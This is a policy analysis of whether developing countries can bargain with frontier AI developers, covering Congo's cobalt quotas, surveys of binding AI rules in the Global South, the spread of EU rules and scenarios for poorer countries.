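Congo mined about 220,000 of the world's 290,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2024, or 76 percent, according to US Geological Survey estimates. In February 2025, with the price at about $22,000 a tonne, the government suspended exports. In October it replaced the suspension with quotas, which allow exports of 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027. By the end of 2025 the price was around $50,000 a tonne.

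The restriction more than doubled the price of cobalt, and Congo may be able to afford to keep it. At the new price, 96,600 tonnes are worth about $4.8 billion, the same as 220,000 tonnes were before. Congo's miners earn less than that in both cases because they export a half-processed material. Over time, buyers can adapt by buying from Indonesia, which produces cobalt as a by-product of nickel, or by using batteries without cobalt, as nearly half of the world's electric cars already do.

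Higher cobalt prices, however, would barely affect an AI developer. Cobalt goes mainly into batteries and strong alloys, and chips contain only tiny amounts. A data centre may have backup batteries with cobalt in them, though cobalt-free ones are common. A very large data centre that draws one gigawatt needs about 83,000 kilowatt-hours of storage for five minutes of battery backup. If its batteries use 0.2 kilograms of cobalt per kilowatt-hour, they contain about 17 tonnes. The whole price rise of 2025 would add roughly half a million dollars to a project that costs more than $30 billion, which is less than 0.002 percent.

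The supply chain from Congo's cobalt to AI developers is also long. Chinese companies own many of Congo's large mines, and China refines more than three-quarters of the world's cobalt. Refiners sell to battery makers, which sell to equipment suppliers, which sell to cloud companies, which rent computers to developers such as Anthropic. If Congo stopped exports to demand better access to Claude, Chinese refiners would suffer first, and they have no influence over Anthropic.

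Data centres use South Africa's metals somewhat more directly. The country mines most of the world's platinum and ruthenium, and hard drives contain thin layers of both. Drive makers would struggle to replace ruthenium quickly, but each drive needs so little that they could stockpile it or pay a much higher price.

Mineral exporters would have a better chance if they bargained with governments. China did this in 2025, when its limits on rare earths helped it win a pause in some American export restrictions. But China also refines most of the world's rare earths, and refining is the step Lamola wants Africa to add. Congo has bargained with Washington too. In December 2025 it signed a partnership that gives American investors preferential access to some of its minerals. In return, it mainly wanted investment and help ending the war in its east. A request for access to frontier models would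 have to compete with those needs.

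## How common binding rules are, and whether they can work

A government bargains from a stronger position, alone or in a group, if it already has a rule that a court or regulator can enforce. Most developing countries have few such rules for AI. Two surveys from 2026 both put the binding share at 22 percent, but the match is a coincidence because they counted different things.

### What 135 countries had by September 2025

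The larger survey, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), used a network of researchers covering 135 countries. They looked for laws, strategies and guidelines in 17 policy areas, such as children's rights, safety and public procurement, between 1 November 2023 and 30 September 2025. A country counted as covering an area if any such text was active there, binding or not.

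| | Global South | Global North |
|---|---|---|
| Areas covered by the average country, out of 17 | 4.7 (2.5 in the first edition) | 11.1 (8.2 in the first edition) |
| Covered areas with a binding rule | 22% | 58% |
| Gains in enforceability since the first edition | 9 | 67 |

The percentages understate the gap, because Southern countries also had binding rules in fewer areas. They averaged about one of the 17 areas, compared with more than six in Northern countries.

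The EU's AI Act explains much of the Northern lead. It accounts for 51 of the 67 Northern gains, because the researchers counted it separately in each of 21 member states and for each area it covers. Without those 51, the North made 16 gains and the South nine. Estonia didn't need much bargaining power of its own to get binding rules because it could rely on the EU's.

Adams and colleagues found evidence that governments were putting their policies into practice in 45 percent of cases in the Global South and 55 percent worldwide. These figures are generous, because a training course counts as evidence. Of the 104 countries with an active framework, 70 had run courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body.

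The survey covers all kinds of AI, so many of the binding rules it counts have little to do with frontier developers. For example, Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law lets people contest fully automated decisions, which affects an employer in Addis Ababa more than it affects OpenAI. The survey also ended too early to include Vietnam's AI law, and it counts China as part of the Global South.

### Rules for general-purpose models

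Schwab and colleagues studied a narrower subject in more detail. They examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills in the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions without a frontier developer, as of 30 July 2026. They left out defence and kept only provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents.

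They found 382 provisions in 101 texts. Of these, 85 (22 percent) were binding and in force, and the EU and Brazil had more than half of them. The sample included seven countries that clearly belong to the Global South:

| Country | Binding rules in force | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 18 provisions in criminal, court and election rules | General AI bill |
| India | One provision, in the 2026 rules on synthetic content | Guidelines, cybersecurity advice, proposals for banks |
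| Peru | Prohibitions in a criminal statute | None counted |
| Chile | None | Bill before the legislature since 2024 |
| Kenya | None | Strategy, code of practice and bill |
| Nigeria | None | Digital economy bill of 2025 |
| South Africa | None | None; a draft policy was withdrawn in April 2026 |

Brazil's binding rules constrain developers less than their total suggests. For example, the duties to assess risks apply to courts that use AI and to people who distribute synthetic campaign material. South Africa had no binding rules to count, although its president signed the September call for mandatory testing of frontier models.

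Binding rules are scarcest on testing. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, only six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. (Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding testing duty for developers, but this conflicts with their own detailed findings on Korea.) None of the seven countries in the table has such a duty. Even the EU doesn't require the testers to be independent of the developer.

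Among the jurisdictions they studied, the authors also found no binding duty outside the EU for providers to report serious AI incidents. Vietnam, which they did not study, has such a duty. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, and warn against generalising from them.

### Why the two figures are not comparable

The larger survey's 22 percent is a share of policy areas, and that survey covers only Southern countries. The smaller survey's figure is a share of individual provisions, and its sample includes Britain, Japan and the EU.

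The share of rules that count as binding can change a great deal depending on whether one counts policy areas or sections. Suppose a country has a statute on AI-generated child abuse images with eight relevant sections, plus a strategy with nine sections, each on a different policy area. Only the statute is binding, so binding rules cover one in ten policy areas but make up eight of the 17 sections, or 47 percent.

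On 9 September 2025, Peru's official gazette published Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, the detailed regulations for a law that promotes the use of AI. Adams and colleagues found that the decree imposes enforceable obligations in 13 of their 17 areas, more than any other framework in the Global South. It prohibits systems that manipulate people's decisions through deception or subliminal techniques, and it requires human review of AI-based systems. Systems used in employment, education or access to essential services can count as high-risk, in which case their effects on human rights must be assessed before use.

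Schwab and colleagues, by contrast, record a criminal statute for Peru but nothing on risk assessment, testing or incident reporting. They presumably left out the decree because it regulates uses of AI without singling out general-purpose models. A Peruvian company that screens job applicants with ChatGPT could therefore have binding duties, even though Peru appears to have no rule about how OpenAI tests the model.

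Peru published its decree three weeks before the larger survey closed, so the country's high score reflects what the text requires and is almost no evidence of enforcement.

### Whether weak bargaining power explains soft law

Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, thinks rules in the Global South stay non-binding because governments lack bargaining power. In a foreword to the survey by Adams and colleagues, he writes that these governments "must regulate technologies they depend on and cannot yet replace". But one of his examples of good binding law comes from Peru, which has no obvious advantage over its neighbours in bargaining with OpenAI.

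Few governments require even their own ministries to list the algorithms they use, which suggests that foreign developers are not the main obstacle to binding rules. No developer could easily stop a ministry from publishing such a list. Only 18 percent of the 135 countries require this kind of disclosure, the lowest figure for any policy area, and only 13 of the 98 Southern countries had any policy or initiative on it.

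Stronger countries don't reliably choose binding law either. Schwab and colleagues counted 25 provisions in Japan, none of them binding. Britain has 12 binding provisions, but none applies to providers of general-purpose models. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding bills in the sample, but none has passed. There is good evidence of opposition at home, though foreign pressure could also be a reason. In Chile, academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the government's text at public hearings, according to an expert consulted for the study.

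Data protection laws also give reason to doubt that a country needs a large market to pass binding rules. Kenya passed one in 2019 and Rwanda in 2021, although both were small markets for Facebook and Google. In Nigeria, bargaining power mattered more in enforcement, and the data regulator settled with Meta for much less than it had ordered the company to pay.

Bargaining power may still help explain who the binding rules cover. Outside the EU and South Korea, they mostly apply to courts, online platforms and others that existing laws already governed. But Britain and Australia follow the same pattern, so part of the explanation is that a regulator can inspect a local company more easily than a laboratory in California.

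### Other explanations for soft law

Limited administrative capacity explains weak implementation well. Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, lists infrastructure, finance, technical expertise and overstretched institutions among the causes, along with bargaining power. Limited capacity explains the shortage of binding texts less fully, because a ministry can easily copy a foreign statute. Still, a careful ministry may prefer guidance to a duty it knows it can't enforce.

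Guidance can also have more force than its legal status suggests. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's 2026 guidance on AI risks its licence. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on commercial websites in Chile now identify themselves as AI, after the consumer agency recommended, but did not require, transparency about AI. A country with capable regulators may therefore need fewer new statutes than the surveys imply.

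Some governments sincerely put growth first. Kenya's Senate committee wanted to protect startups, and Argentina's president promised the UN that he would not regulate pre-emptively. Schwab and colleagues observe that countries with more developed AI industries tend to choose voluntary rules, which is consistent with wanting to protect local companies. A preference for growth is hard to distinguish from weak bargaining power, because a minister who drops a rule may be doing so out of desire for a data centre or fear of losing one.

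Governments that keep their rules light may still not attract data centres. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* reports that in November 2026 President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas.

The field is also young. Governments wrote much of the material in the smaller survey between 2023 and 2026, while the technology was changing quickly and the definition of general-purpose AI was unsettled. Soft law may be an early step toward binding law. The EU took about three years to pass its AI Act, so Chile's two-year wait is not unusual, though Brazil's is already longer.

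### A comparison that could separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare three duties within the same country. The table shows what each explanation would lead us to expect if it were the only one at work:

| Explanation | Foreign developers report incidents | Local banks report AI incidents | Ministries list their own AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak bargaining power | Voluntary | Binding | Binding |
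| Limited capacity | Voluntary | Binding only where the bank supervisor is capable | Binding, since a list is cheap |
| Preference for growth | Voluntary | Voluntary, even with a capable supervisor | Binding |
| Young field | Voluntary now, binding later | Voluntary now, binding later | Voluntary now, binding later |

The rarity of the last duty supports the young-field explanation, or the simpler explanation that governments dislike scrutiny, which neither foreword emphasises.

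Researchers would then have to compare countries with similar administrations but markets of different value to developers. Schwab and colleagues already record who bears each duty, so their data would be a useful start, but they cover only seven developing countries, too few for this comparison. Drafting histories would also help. Vietnam dropped several duties on foreign companies between October and December 2025, and records of who asked for each change would be better evidence than the final text.

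On present evidence, weak bargaining power explains poor enforcement against foreign companies better than it explains the shortage of binding law.

### Whether to regulate developers at all

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that countries without a frontier developer should govern how people use AI models and stop trying to constrain how companies build them. Schwab and colleagues summarise his reasons. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically risky. International agreements can't bind a US government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Earlier technology rules reached across borders partly because few politicians were following the issue, but many now follow AI.

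Leicht and Ball (2026) argue more hopefully in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. But they mean countries with working bureaucracies and industries. The text on the Foundation for American Innovation's website explicitly contrasts middle powers with the least developed nations, which lack such institutions. The argument therefore suits Brazil or India better than Congo.

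Leicht doesn't think using AI well is enough. In an interview presented by Reed, he warns that countries without frontier models will remain customers, and proposes that allied democracies spend about $500 billion over four years on frontier models of their own. That is $125 billion a year, close to Kenya's entire annual GDP, so a poorer country could join only as a minor partner.

Schwab and colleagues reply that the countries in their sample have mostly done what Leicht recommends. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 concern what a system is capable of, and 13 concern a harmful result. They consider this a deliberate design rather than a failed attempt to regulate developers. The drawback is that regulators can test a capability before release but can punish a forbidden use only after somebody has tried it.

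They suggest giving testing bodies some authority. Eleven jurisdictions have such a body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. A national institute with legal powers would help most in a country that developers don't want to leave. Elsewhere, developers could ignore the institute's findings as easily as they could ignore a fine.

Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect* that states retain great power over markets, infrastructure and companies, but a handful of companies decide what to build, with what safeguards, and when to release it. How much a state can influence those decisions depends on what it controls. The Lowy Institute commentary argues that conditions on market access matter most for wealthy countries such as Australia, and that a company could dismiss one country's concerns more easily than a whole bloc's. Poorer countries can sometimes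 refuse deals too. In November 2026 the Philippines declined, for the time being, to sign a deal for data centres that would operate under US law.

A state can also align closely with a superpower. According to Chatham House, this can be rational for a state with limited technical capacity, but the state may have to accept the superpower's standards and rules. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, calls Leicht's proposal that Europe tie its industry to American laboratories "a recipe for further capture". Any such danger would be greater for a country with fewer alternatives.

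For most poorer countries, Leicht's advice seems right about pre-release approval but too sweeping about everything else. If Kenya required approval and a developer refused to apply, Kenya could only block the model, and attackers abroad would still have it. But Kenya could reasonably ask for copies of the test results and incident reports that the developer already prepares for the EU. Sending them would take the developer little effort, and Kenyan hospitals and banks would learn from them what to watch for.

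### How far European rules spread

European law may also give developing countries some protection, even if they pass no laws of their own. This happened with privacy, when companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and then had little economic reason to keep a weaker system for other markets.

Researchers disagree about whether AI will follow the same path. According to Schwab and colleagues, Christoph thinks companies will vary only the paperwork, while Iradukunda, who wrote for the African research group ILINA Program, thinks the EU's code of practice will shape the model everywhere.

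They disagree less than it appears, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, which European rules may eventually require developers to change. Suppose those rules lead a developer to train its model to refuse help with biological weapons. A user in Nairobi would probably get the same refusal. But the Kenyan government would have no right to see the test results, filters outside the model could still vary by country, and the model might refuse a request in English but answer it in Swahili.

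The protection also depends on how well the EU enforces its rules. The code's detailed measures bind only the companies that sign it, and Iradukunda considers the AI Office under-resourced. Few other legislatures have copied the EU's approach to general-purpose models. South Korea came closest, but set a higher threshold for its stricter duties. The EU applies its stricter duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which it presumes pose systemic risk, while Korea requires 10²⁶ operations and two further conditions.

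Iradukunda suggests that Southern governments keep their own records of serious incidents and share them with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information and order a company to fix, restrict or withdraw a model. Kenya, for example, could give evidence to a regulator with power over the developer. The Office would still decide what to do with that evidence, and withdrawing a model from the European market would not remove it from Kenya.

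### Four scenarios for a poorer country

The best choice also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his two co-authors distinguish four scenarios by the speed of frontier progress and the size of the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. They write for middle powers, so the last column extends their reasoning to a poorer country:

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What it implies for a poorer country |
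|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Seek access through allies or a regional group; protect critical systems first |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Use the time to build institutions that developers and Washington will trust with restricted models |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Spend on electricity, skills and rapid adoption; keep rules simple enough to revise often |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Compare suppliers, demand better terms and train regulators gradually |

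In Chokepoint World, companies prevent rivals from copying their models, and the US government restricts the most powerful models for security reasons. The authors advise middle powers to find a position in the AI supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Few poorer countries have such a position. Congo's cobalt, for example, matters far more to battery makers than to AI developers. A country without such a position would have little hope of imposing conditions on a developer, though it could still regulate its own banks and hospitals.

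A small gap would give a poorer country much more choice. African developers who choose models on price and access, as Munga describes, would lose little by switching, so their governments could ask more of OpenAI or Anthropic. But if people switched to open-weight models, some of the most capable systems in the country would have no seller for the government to bargain with. A duty to report incidents would then have to fall on whoever runs the model, such as a local hospital or software company.

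The scenarios may also change over time or differ by task. India can already choose among good, cheap models for translation, but it spent months negotiating for Mythos. The authors recommend keeping options open and gathering information while the future is unclear. A poorer country could do this fairly cheaply by signing short contracts, testing open-weight models in local languages and training a few officials to judge the results.
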